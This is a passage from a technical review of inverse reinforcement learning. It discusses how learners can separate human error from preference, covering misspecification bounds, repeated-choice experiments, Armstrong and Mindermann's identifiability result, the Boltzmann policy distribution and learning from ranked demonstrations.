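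This requires two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits best. The other, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward everywhere as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

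Even when the assumptions hold, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If a person chooses between two options whose rewards differ by up to 4, and β̂ = 1, then c is about 0.018, and a divergence of only 0.01 nats still allows a squared error of 1.1. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for short-sighted people, which is proportional to the error in the discount factor. With the settings of their grid experiment and a person whose γ is 0.9 instead of 0.98, this limit is 1,200 nats per choice.

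The theorem is consistent with the finding by Skalse and Abate that a tiny error in the discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, including many that differ only by potential shaping, while Hong and colleagues assume this ambiguity doesn't arise. The theorem is also consistent with the results of Chan and colleagues. When a short-sighted person takes a near reward worth 1 instead of a far one worth 4, a model with β̂ = 10 has a large error of 30 nats.

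In experiments, Hong and colleagues inferred rewards much more accurately than the theorems guarantee. On three grids, simulated people could take a nearby reward of 1 or risk a longer trip past lava to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Some people were short-sighted, and others underestimated the 30 percent chance of slipping in the wrong direction. As D increased, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players misjudged the power of their engines or were only partway through their training.

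Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. A learner that assumes skillful play can therefore mistake the crash site for the intended landing site. To test this, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recordings and used it as the demonstrator. They gave the learner models of the demonstrator that mixed this human policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the human policy's share grew, and they saw no sign that a slightly wrong model could produce a terrible estimate.

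This is encouraging, but mixing in the true human policy is an unusually safe way to improve a model. If that policy makes up 10 percent of the mixture, the model gives every human action at least a tenth of its real probability, so no action can provide more than 2.3 nats of false evidence against the true reward. Allowing for lapses gives similar protection. A psychological theory that was right about gravity but left out slow reactions would lack it, because the theory could still assign almost no probability to some of the players' ordinary moves. The test also had only one unknown number, the position of the pad, so it can't show what happens when a learner could attribute the same mistake to several different preferences.

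## Whether data can separate error from preference

Most methods so far need someone to specify in advance how people err. Ideally, a learner would find this out from the behavior itself, and it can partly do so by watching people face the same choice more than once.

### What repetition can show

Suppose an observer watches a driver twice at each of many forks, and the driver takes the worse road 27 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere, the driver makes the same choice both times at 61 percent of the forks (0.73² + 0.27²). If the mistakes are fully systematic, the driver makes the same choice both times at every fork, including the 27 percent where that choice is wrong. The observer can distinguish these cases by counting how often the two choices match, without knowing which road is better at any fork.

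Counting how often someone repeats a choice doesn't show whether the choice is a mistake. A driver who takes the ring road every morning may like it or may wrongly believe that both river crossings are closed, and both explanations predict the same route tomorrow. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

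Varied choices don't prove error either. As in the economists' model, the driver may have private reasons that change from day to day.

### How consistent human errors are

Experimenters can tell a repeated error from a preference if they set the goal themselves. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) showed people rapid sequences of tilted, striped patterns, called cards. Participants said which of two or three decks the cards came from. The decks overlapped, so each card was only weak evidence, but Bayes' rule gives a best answer for every sequence.

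In one of their experiments, each sequence appeared twice, at different times and without warning. Twenty people took part, and the analysis covers 18 of them. It assumes that

perceived evidence = correct evidence + f(tilt) + random fluctuation.

The bias f is the same whenever a given tilt appears, so it pushes a person toward the same answer both times, while the fluctuation is new each time. Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated from how often the two answers matched that consistent biases made up 33 percent of the deviation from ideal reasoning with two decks and 37 percent with three. The rest was variable. These percentages are shares of the variance in the evidence people seemed to act on, not of their wrong answers.

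The method measures consistent error but doesn't identify its causes. To look for them, Drugowitsch and colleagues also shuffled the order of the cards or mirrored their tilts, which wouldn't change an ideal reasoner's answers. People's answers matched less often after these changes. People gave too much weight to recent cards and to tilts close to vertical or horizontal. These two biases explained 72 percent of the consistent error with two decks but only 46 percent with three, so even in a simple laboratory task, much of the consistent error had no known cause.

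Consistent error was the smaller part, but it could distort the inferred rewards more because it doesn't average out over repeated choices as independent noise does. Biases that change direction between situations may partly cancel out.

The variable part doesn't fit the usual noise model well either. In another experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues compared noise in perceiving the cards, noise in combining the evidence, and noise in the final choice. Noise in the final choice is equivalent to a softmax over the total evidence with a constant β, so it should be the same however many cards there are. But the variance of the noise grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, and the data fitted far better with noise in combining the evidence, which psychologists call computational noise, as the review *Noise in Cognition* explains. For a softmax to match this growth, β would have to be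 roughly half as large for 16 cards as for four. So a β estimated from simple choices may be too high for complicated ones.

Variable behavior can also come from a fixed mistake. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, imagine a politician whose true approval rating is always 60 percent. Every week, one company polls 900 people and another polls 100, and the politician takes a simple average of the two results. This estimate has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the politician weighted the polls by sample size. The averaging rule never changes, but an observer who can't see the polls might think the politician's judgment is erratic. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* similarly distinguishes intrinsic noise from oversensitivity to particular observations.

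Repeating identical inputs, as Drugowitsch and colleagues did, would show that the politician's rule is consistent. But a fixed mistake can also amplify noise inside the brain, which no experimenter can hold constant. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors of striped patterns and added slight noise to the image. The output of the detector designed for the wrong stripe width had a standard deviation 54 times that of the best detector. Repeating the inputs would make nearly all of this variation look random, even though correcting the detector would remove it. Drugowitsch and colleagues attribute the variable error in their experiment to imprecise mental computation, but their test can't rule out this kind of amplification.

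The cause of the deviations may not matter much for reward inference. Both of Beck and colleagues' examples are right on average, so a learner could treat the deviations as noise if it used the right noise level. It matters more how much of the error in everyday decisions is consistent, and judgments of three cards per second are weak evidence about that. Participants also learned the correct deck after each answer, which may have limited some biases.

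### Why behavior fixes only a combination

Outside the laboratory, nobody gives the learner the person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behavior can reveal it without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. In their setup, the learner already has the person's policy π, meaning what they do in every state, so more observations would add no information. A pair is compatible with the behavior if p(R) = π.

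Their theorem states that for every reward there is a planner that makes it compatible with the behavior. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. For a driver who always takes the town road and the bridge, these three pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward per ten minutes | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | −1 | The driver wants to save time and succeeds |
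| Fully anti-rational | +1 | The driver wants a long drive and always does the worst thing for that goal |
| Indifferent | 0 | The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed habit |

Watching the driver on other maps doesn't show which pair of planner and reward is correct. If the bridge closes, the rational driver takes the fastest remaining route to save time. The anti-rational driver wants a long drive and takes the same route because it is the worst way to get one. The indifferent planner also fits, because it can include a habit for every map. But the pairs lead to very different advice. A navigation system designed on the assumption that the driver is anti-rational would recommend a 30-minute route.

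The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. Because it depends only on the product of β and the Q-values, a person with coefficient β and reward R behaves exactly like one with coefficient −β and reward −R. The modeler can exclude the second description by assuming that β is positive, but can't infer this from the data.

In Bayesian terms, the learner needs the probability of the behavior given the reward:

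P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p) P(p).

Without a prior P(p) over planners, this probability is undefined. The learner can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy, some reward makes the learner's regret at least half the largest regret possible. For example, if two options can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no policy has a lower worst case.

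### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists normally do, does not rule out seemingly far-fetched ones like the anti-rational driver. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

Take any compatible pair, including the true one. A program that produces it can apply the planner to the reward to get the behavior π. A few more instructions turn π into the indifferent pair, by making a planner that always returns π and adding a reward of zero. Therefore

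K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The same argument works for a reward that pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, combined with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Under that pair, the person never makes a mistake.

Reversing the true pair is even easier. Let −p be the planner that does for each reward what p would do for its opposite, so that −p applied to −R gives the same behavior as p applied to R. The program needs only two extra minus signs. If they add at most 10 bits, and each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the prior odds between the true pair and its reverse are at most 1,024 to 1 in either direction. Observing behavior never changes those odds, because both pairs predict it equally well.

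The size of c depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could represent the true pair with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to languages in which these operations are short. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. The true pair would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is true, favoring simpler pairs favors the wrong ones. If it is false, the true and absurd pairs are roughly tied in simplicity.

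Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because producing π takes about as long as it did before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude that pair, but not the reversed one, whose planner and reward are about as complex as the originals.

### Assumptions that get around the result

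Separating error from preference requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

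Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids the result by assuming a planner, such as Boltzmann choice with a positive β. A weaker assumption is that people do better as they gain experience, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues rely on it in their guarantees for people who are still learning. Experiments need assumptions too. If the ring-road driver switches to the bridge after hearing that it is open, we can conclude that the ring road was a mistake only if we assume that people choose better when they know more, because an anti-rational driver who wanted a long drive would also switch.

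Looking inside the person's decision process could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his cards are better because he seems confident. She calls in both cases, but the calculation behind the call is different. Someone who could read that calculation could tell which goal she had, but only by assuming they knew what its parts stood for, which is far from obvious in a brain.

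### Naming the biases in advance

Evans and colleagues show how much the inferred preference can depend on which biases the learner considers. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 and 3.23). A person who discounts this way may plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when the day comes.

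In their example, someone walks to lunch three times, eating twice at a donut store and once at a vegetarian cafe. Each meal has an immediate and a delayed reward, so donuts can be tempting when the store is nearby even if the cafe is better overall. On the trip to the cafe, the person takes a longer route that doesn't pass the donut store. The detour makes sense for someone who prefers the cafe but expects to give in to temptation on the shorter route.

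The learner infers the person's rewards, beliefs, noise level and discounting together. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, even though the person chose donuts twice as often. A learner that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise.

The 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, and it increases if the learner starts out thinking high noise is less likely. A single walk can also fit several biases. In another example, the person heads toward the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way, having ignored a closer branch of the same store. They may have given in to temptation, or they may not have known the closer branch was open. When Evans and colleagues told people nothing about the walker's preferences or knowledge, both they and the model favored temptation less than explanations based on false beliefs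 or a preference for one branch.

Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people what the walker in the three-trip example preferred, and 54 percent said the cafe. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the model. Because the walker was fictional, even a larger majority would show only that people share the model's assumptions, not that the model was right.

### Learning the planner from data

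Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as ignoring bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

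Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each move. Training can adjust the network to fit behavior under known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit behavior under a known planner. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone doesn't rule out an anti-rational person, who could also plan consistently, so each of their two algorithms adds another.

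- **Algorithm 1** assumes that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
- **Algorithm 2** assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and used it to make initial guesses at the rewards behind 8,000 policies. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

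The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. The simulated demonstrators were either unbiased or had one of five biases: hyperbolic discounting with foresight about changes of mind, hyperbolic discounting without it, a short planning horizon, overconfidence about where a move would lead, or underconfidence about it. Shah and colleagues tested each of these six types with and without Boltzmann noise. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational behavior and kept it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tested an exact planner that assumed almost no noise.

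The score is the true reward earned by planning for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the published scores over the six types gives:

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
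| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both algorithms beat the fixed assumptions overall, but most of this advantage seems to come from adapting to the noise rather than learning the biases. Algorithm 2 does only about as well as the optimal assumption when there is no noise, and about as well as the Boltzmann assumption when there is. Algorithm 1 clearly beats the Boltzmann assumption with noisy demonstrators, mainly because it does better on those with hyperbolic discounting. It scored about 99 for the two types with that bias, compared with 74 to 77 under the Boltzmann assumption.

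Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from the network's approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 88.5 for Algorithm 2. The exact planner also did better for every noiseless biased demonstrator, even though it had no information about the biases. They suggest one reason is that a learner can do well on these grids just by finding the best square, and a biased demonstrator often ends up there anyway.

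The comparison is less clear for noisy demonstrators, where the exact planner mostly did badly because it assumed almost no noise. Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner with the right noise level, so the results don't show how much the approximation worsens performance in that case. The demonstrators were also simulated and used the same planner on every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

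They also ran Algorithm 2 without first training the network to plan optimally, which removes the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. The score was 2.6 for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about what the demonstrator wanted. Yet this version predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps with the same rewards but different walls, while the full algorithm predicted 63.6 percent.

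## The Boltzmann policy distribution

Instead of learning from data how people err, a learner can keep the Boltzmann formula and change what the person is assumed to choose. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that a person draws a whole policy and then sticks to it. The probability of drawing policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return from following π. Good policies are exponentially more likely than bad ones, but someone who draws a bad one keeps repeating its mistakes.

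The paper's example is a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. The standard Boltzmann model treats those four choices as unrelated mistakes, so an observer who uses it and knows that the commuter wants a short trip still expects B on the fifth day. With the Boltzmann policy distribution, the observer expects A, because a policy that led to A four times will probably lead to A again.

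In the standard model, the reward and β determine the person's policy completely. An observer who knows both can learn nothing more from earlier actions. In the Boltzmann policy distribution, the observer doesn't know which policy the person drew, and every action is evidence about it:

P(next action | history) = ∫ π(next action | current state) P(π | history) dπ.

Laidlaw and Dragan cite psychological research on how consistently people behave, and suggest fixed biases, muscle memory and limited computing power as possible reasons.

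### Four mornings on the same route

Laidlaw and Dragan's observer knows the reward. The simplified calculation below, which is not one of their results, illustrates how their assumption would affect an observer who had to infer the reward.

Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and two candidate rewards that start out equally likely. Under one reward, A is better by 1, and under the other, B is. Let β be 1 and J be the value of a single day's trip. Policies are deterministic, so the commuter takes the same route every day. The observer sees the commuter take A four times.

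If each day is a separate choice, each day on A multiplies the odds that the reward favors A by e. After four days, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 98 percent. If the commuter instead drew one policy, the record contains only one choice. "Always A" is e times as likely under the reward that favors A, so the probability is 73 percent. The first morning reveals the policy, so the probability is still 73 percent after 100 mornings on A.

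This would also have helped in the earlier example of the short-sighted person who makes five identical trips to the near reward. A learner that assumes one deterministic policy would keep the probability it assigns to the far reward's true value at 9 percent, instead of lowering it to about 1 in 660.

Drawing a whole policy accounts for a mistake that recurs at one fork, but not automatically for a bias that affects many unrelated forks. Suppose the commuter passes four separate forks each morning, each with a scenic road and a fast one, and takes the scenic road at all four. If J is a sum of separate terms, one for each fork, the policy's choices at the forks are independent, and the odds that the commuter prefers scenery are again 55 to 1. Those odds are too high if all four choices have one cause, such as a faulty map that shows scenic roads as shorter than they are.

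The 73 percent also depends on J covering just one day. If J covers all four days, the two policies differ by 4 and the probability is 98 percent under either assumption. Laidlaw and Dragan define J as the discounted return over an unlimited future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting habit that loses 1 a day loses 9 in total by their formula. At β = 1, a single morning on A would give odds of e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1, the same as nine separate choices would give. β would have to be 1/9 to bring the probability back to 73 percent. In this model, β measures how rarely people settle into bad habits, so a value estimated from separate choices doesn't apply.

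### Computing a distribution over policies

The commuter in this calculation has only two possible policies. In most tasks, a policy assigns a probability to every action in every state, and nobody can list all the possibilities. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network to generate policies. It takes the current state s and a vector z of random numbers, and outputs the probability of each action:

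π(· | s) = f_θ(s, z), with z drawn from a normal distribution.

Each z stands for one policy, so holding z fixed while the state changes gives one person's behavior throughout the task, and drawing a new z gives another person's. Laidlaw and Dragan used a z with two numbers in a small grid where someone walks back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. After training, one number controlled which way the person went around the obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way they went around it on the way back.

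Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to bring its distribution over policies, q, as close as possible to the Boltzmann policy distribution in KL divergence. This amounts to maximizing

E[βJ(π)] + H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The first term rewards policies that do well, and the second rewards variety. Without the second, the network could produce the same optimal policy for every z.

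A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can improve the first term, but the entropy is too hard to calculate directly. Laidlaw and Dragan rewrite it as a constant minus the KL divergence between q and a base distribution, which describes how likely each policy would be if rewards didn't matter. To estimate that divergence, they train a second network, the discriminator, to give high scores to the first network's policies and low scores to policies from the base distribution. A perfectly trained discriminator gives policy π the score

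d(π) = log [q(π) / p_base(π)],

and the average of this score over policies drawn from q is exactly the divergence. The policy network then maximizes E[βJ(π) − d(π)]. It has to earn reward while producing policies that the discriminator can't easily distinguish from random ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan found that this kind of training tends to be unstable. They gave the discriminator only ten states and actions from each policy, because with more it could separate the two groups too easily. The resulting distribution is an approximation based on these small samples, and its accuracy is hard to check in a large task.

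### How consistent people are assumed to be

The base distribution determines how consistent the simulated people are. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each state independently from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) with one parameter, α. When α is small, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state. At α = 1, every mixture of actions is equally likely.

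For the commuter with two routes, a policy is just the probability p of taking A each morning. If J again covers one day, its distribution is

P(p) ∝ p^(α−1) (1−p)^(α−1) exp(±βp),

with a plus sign if the reward favors A and a minus sign if it favors B. The table extends the simplified calculation to different values of α, with β = 1. In the first two columns, the observer knows that A is the worse route. In the last, the observer has to infer the reward from four mornings on A.

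| Assumption | Chance of A on day 1 | Chance of A on day 5, after four days of A | Probability of the reward favoring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | 27% | 27% | 98% |
| One policy, deterministic | 27% | 100% | 73% |
| One policy, α = 0.2 | 33% | 95% | 71% |
| One policy, α = 1 | 42% | 81% | 66% |

More mornings on A slowly raise the last two figures, but they can't exceed 73 percent however many times the learner sees this one choice. This limit reduces how far a person's lasting mistake can mislead the learner. In the earlier example of the person with a lasting false belief about B, a learner that counted 100 choices separately gave the true reward a probability of 0.00005. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution with the same β of 0.5, the probability is about 0.48. The learner is no longer nearly certain of the wrong reward, but it still slightly favors it because it can't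 tell an error from a preference.

This protection limits what the learner can infer when mistakes really are independent. A commuter who decides afresh each morning with β = 1 takes the better route 73 percent of the time. A learner that treats the choices as separate eventually becomes certain of the right reward. One that assumes a single policy levels off at 61 percent confidence, because a policy of taking the better route 73 percent of the time isn't much more likely under the right reward than under the other. It can learn more only by seeing the person make other kinds of choice.

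### Predicting the next action

To predict what a person will do next, the observer has to work out which values of z fit the person's actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods.

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior over z by giving each number in z its own independent normal distribution. It adjusts the means and variances after every action. The method is slow, and it can't represent a belief with two separate peaks, such as the belief that a person has one of two very different styles of play.

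The alternative predicts actions without computing the posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from the trained distribution and generated one trajectory from each. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict each action from everything before it in the trajectory. Because each simulated person follows one policy throughout, the transformer can use early actions to predict later ones more accurately. Training requires only the reward and a simulator of the task, not human data.

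Laidlaw and Dragan first tested prediction on simulated people in the apple-picking grid. Each person had a usual way around the obstacle and took it between 50 and 100 percent of the time. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted their moves better than the standard model did, especially when the people were consistent. It was better even for people who picked a side at random each time, because they still always walked straight to the tree and back. The Boltzmann policy distribution could learn this, while the standard model kept assigning some probability to their turning around.

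### People in a simulated kitchen

The main tests used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings, about three minutes long, of pairs of people playing in three kitchens called Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At each step, a model predicted a player's next action from the play so far. The score was cross-entropy, the average of −log P(actual action), so confident wrong predictions count heavily.

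In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model and a policy trained to play optimally with itself predicted players' moves no better than a random guess. The Boltzmann policy distribution with a transformer did nearly as well as behavior cloning, which trains a network to imitate recordings of other people in the same kitchen. It did worse with variational inference than with the transformer. Laidlaw and Dragan also show a player in each kitchen who returns to the same situation several times and makes the same poor move each time. The Boltzmann policy distribution came to predict the poor move, while the standard model kept predicting a move the player didn't make.

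The players' consistency seems to matter. In all three kitchens, a transformer predicted best with α = 0.2, which assumes more consistent people than α = 1. An imitation network updated during the game, without any earlier human data, generally predicted less well than the Boltzmann policy distribution, so adapting to the player isn't enough by itself.

The gap between the models is harder to interpret because Laidlaw and Dragan didn't fit β to the recordings. They set it to 10 for both Boltzmann models because anything lower produced policies that earned almost nothing. At β = 0, the standard model's predictions are exactly random, so with a fitted β it should do at least as well as random guessing. The comparison shows that the standard model predicts poorly at β = 10, but it doesn't show how well the model could predict with a fitted β.

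A model that ignored the reward and started from random policies at first seemed to rival both behavior cloning and the Boltzmann policy distribution, mainly because it predicted that players would do nothing, which is what they do on most steps. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those steps, the reward-free model predicted poorly and the standard Boltzmann model improved. The Boltzmann policy distribution still predicted better than both of these models, although it picked the right action slightly less often than behavior cloning.

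### Cooperating with a simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial players to work with each model of a person, then paired them with a simulated partner, a behavior-cloned policy trained on recordings set aside for this purpose. No people took part in these tests, but earlier research had found that scores with such a partner correlate well with scores with real people.

Players trained with the standard Boltzmann model tended to do badly. Those trained with policies drawn from the Boltzmann policy distribution did better in every kitchen and came close to players trained with a behavior-cloned partner. The largest remaining gap seems to be in Forced Coordination. Laidlaw and Dragan tentatively link this gap to the lower accuracy on steps where people act.

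If the advantage comes from recognizing a partner's habits, a player that remembers the partner's earlier actions should do better than one that sees only the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan trained both kinds and found little difference. They suspect that players with memory are hard to train. Their attempt to train one directly failed, so they gave the player the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict people's actions, and trained the player for twice as long.

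The simulated partner may also have given players little to remember, because it learned from many people and its behavior probably averages out their individual habits. The players without memory can't have adapted to their partner, so their advantage must come from having practiced with a wider range of partners. Such practice is useful for cooperation, but the advantage doesn't show that the players worked out anything about their partner.

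### From predicting behavior to inferring rewards

The reward was known in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the standard model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behavior. They expect the Boltzmann policy distribution to infer rewards better because it predicts behavior better, but leave testing this to future work.

Their argument is too strong in one direction. A learner with β̂ = 5 badly mispredicts a person with β = 0.5, yet with enough independent choices it still picks the right one of two mirror-image rewards. Better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference either. In the commuter example with deterministic policies, the observer predicts A on the fifth day with certainty under both candidate rewards, so a correct prediction doesn't help it tell which reward is true. Hong and colleagues found that more accurate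 models of people usually led to more accurate rewards, but they improved their models by making them closer to the person's policy under the true reward, which is different from learning the person's habits during the task.

To infer a reward, the learner would have to compare how well each candidate explains the whole record:

P(D|R) = ∫ P(D|π) P(π|R) dπ.

The trained networks could estimate this, for instance by multiplying the transformer's predictions for each action. But the distribution P(π|R) changes with R, and Laidlaw and Dragan trained a policy network for one reward at a time. In Overcooked, that took 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, or 50 million in total. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 candidate rewards in their grid, and repeating the training for that many would take 50 billion steps. A single network that takes the reward as an extra input could avoid much of this training.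 Even then, small errors in each candidate's distribution could add up over a long record and determine which reward seems to fit best.

The model also requires people to be close to optimal, as Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge. It makes bad policies exponentially unlikely, so its noise is light-tailed in the return of the whole policy. If a harmless-looking habit lowers the true return by 20, then at β = 1 it can provide up to about 20 nats of evidence against the true reward. The learner counts that evidence only once, but this is enough to make it infer the wrong reward.

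An older method avoids training a new distribution of policies for each reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, consider the softmax awkward and hard to justify, and find it more natural to state how close to optimal a person probably is. Their method first infers a posterior over policies from the person's actions, without using any reward. It then calculates each plausible policy's loss under each candidate reward, and combines these losses with a prior on ε, an upper bound on the loss of the person's policy. For a given ε, the method rules out every reward under which the policy's loss is ε or more.

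Applied to the simplified commuter, their method is also unaffected by repetition. Suppose the prior on ε is exponential with a rate of 1 and the observer is sure that the policy is "always A". Always taking A loses nothing under the reward that favors A and loses 1 under the other. If ε is at most 1 (a probability of 63 percent), only the reward favoring A remains. Otherwise both remain and the observer splits the probability evenly. The reward favoring A therefore gets a probability of 82 percent, whether the record covers four mornings or 400. This differs from 73 percent because the prior describes the commuter's losses differently, not because there is more evidence.

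No published test appears to use the Boltzmann policy distribution itself to infer rewards. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) mention richer models of systematic error but start from demonstrations they assume are Boltzmann-rational.

Laidlaw and Dragan have since worked on inferring goals with other models of people. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an artificial assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. The researchers compared eight models of human builders, but not the Boltzmann policy distribution. The two models based only on reward predicted people's actions badly, with cross-entropies of 12.2 and 6.9 when people built alone, compared with 1.9 for the best imitation model. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. It had a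 cross-entropy of 2.0 and built about as fast as people.

One of their findings does support the idea behind the Boltzmann policy distribution. Imitation models that used a player's earlier actions predicted better than models that saw only the current state. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can represent a mixture of people, including people of different skill levels.

A learner gets this benefit only if it keeps track of which policy the person seems to be following. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give their robot a set of possible policies for each goal, such as different orders in which a cook might add the ingredients of an omelette. But at every step, the robot gives all the policies for a goal equal weight, regardless of what the person has already done. Suppose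 two goals start out equally likely, one compatible with always taking A or always taking B, and the other only with always taking A. After the person takes A four times, averaging at each step gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor of the second goal. Keeping track of whole policies gives 2 to 1, because a person with the first goal had a one-in-two chance of always taking A.

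## Learning rewards from ranked demonstrations

The Boltzmann policy distribution allows for lasting habits, but it still assumes that a person's behavior is close to optimal overall. If the person also says which of their attempts were better, a learner doesn't need that assumption.

Suppose a driver who is new in town makes three trips to work, which take 60, 50 and 40 minutes. The fastest route takes 20. A learner that assumes near-optimal driving has to infer that the slow roads are rewarding in some way. Now suppose the driver also ranks the third trip best and the first worst. A reward that falls by 1 for every ten minutes of travel fits this ranking, and it implies that a 20-minute trip would be better still, although the driver has never made one. The learner can infer this reward from the ranking without explaining why the driver took any particular turn.

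Comparing attempts can also cancel out a systematic error. If the driver wrongly believes that the bridge is closed, all three trips avoid it. A learner that treats the trips as good choices then infers that the driver dislikes the bridge. But a dislike of the bridge would affect all three returns equally, so the ranking provides no evidence of it.

### How far a ranking narrows down the reward

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and Φ lists a trajectory's total for each feature. If one trajectory is better than another, then

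w·(Φ_better − Φ_worse) > 0.

Ranking one trajectory above another rules out half of all possible weight vectors, as well as the all-zero reward, which would make the two trajectories equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that a ranking of all possible policies leaves a set of candidate rewards no larger in volume than the set left by knowing only which policy is best. The result doesn't cover a ranking of a few poor attempts, which leaves out the best policy.

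They also give a formula for how many random comparisons are enough to eliminate x percent of the candidates: log₂(1/(1 − x/100)), or about seven for 99 percent. The formula assumes that each comparison halves the remaining candidates, but when all the comparisons agree with one true reward, later ones increasingly repeat earlier ones. With two reward weights, seven random comparisons leave an eighth of the candidates on average, rather than the hundredth that the formula gives. Rankings also contain repetition. Twelve attempts form 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbors in the ranking imply the other 55.

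Another of their theorems guarantees that the learned policy beats the average demonstration if

best possible return − average return of the demonstrations > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

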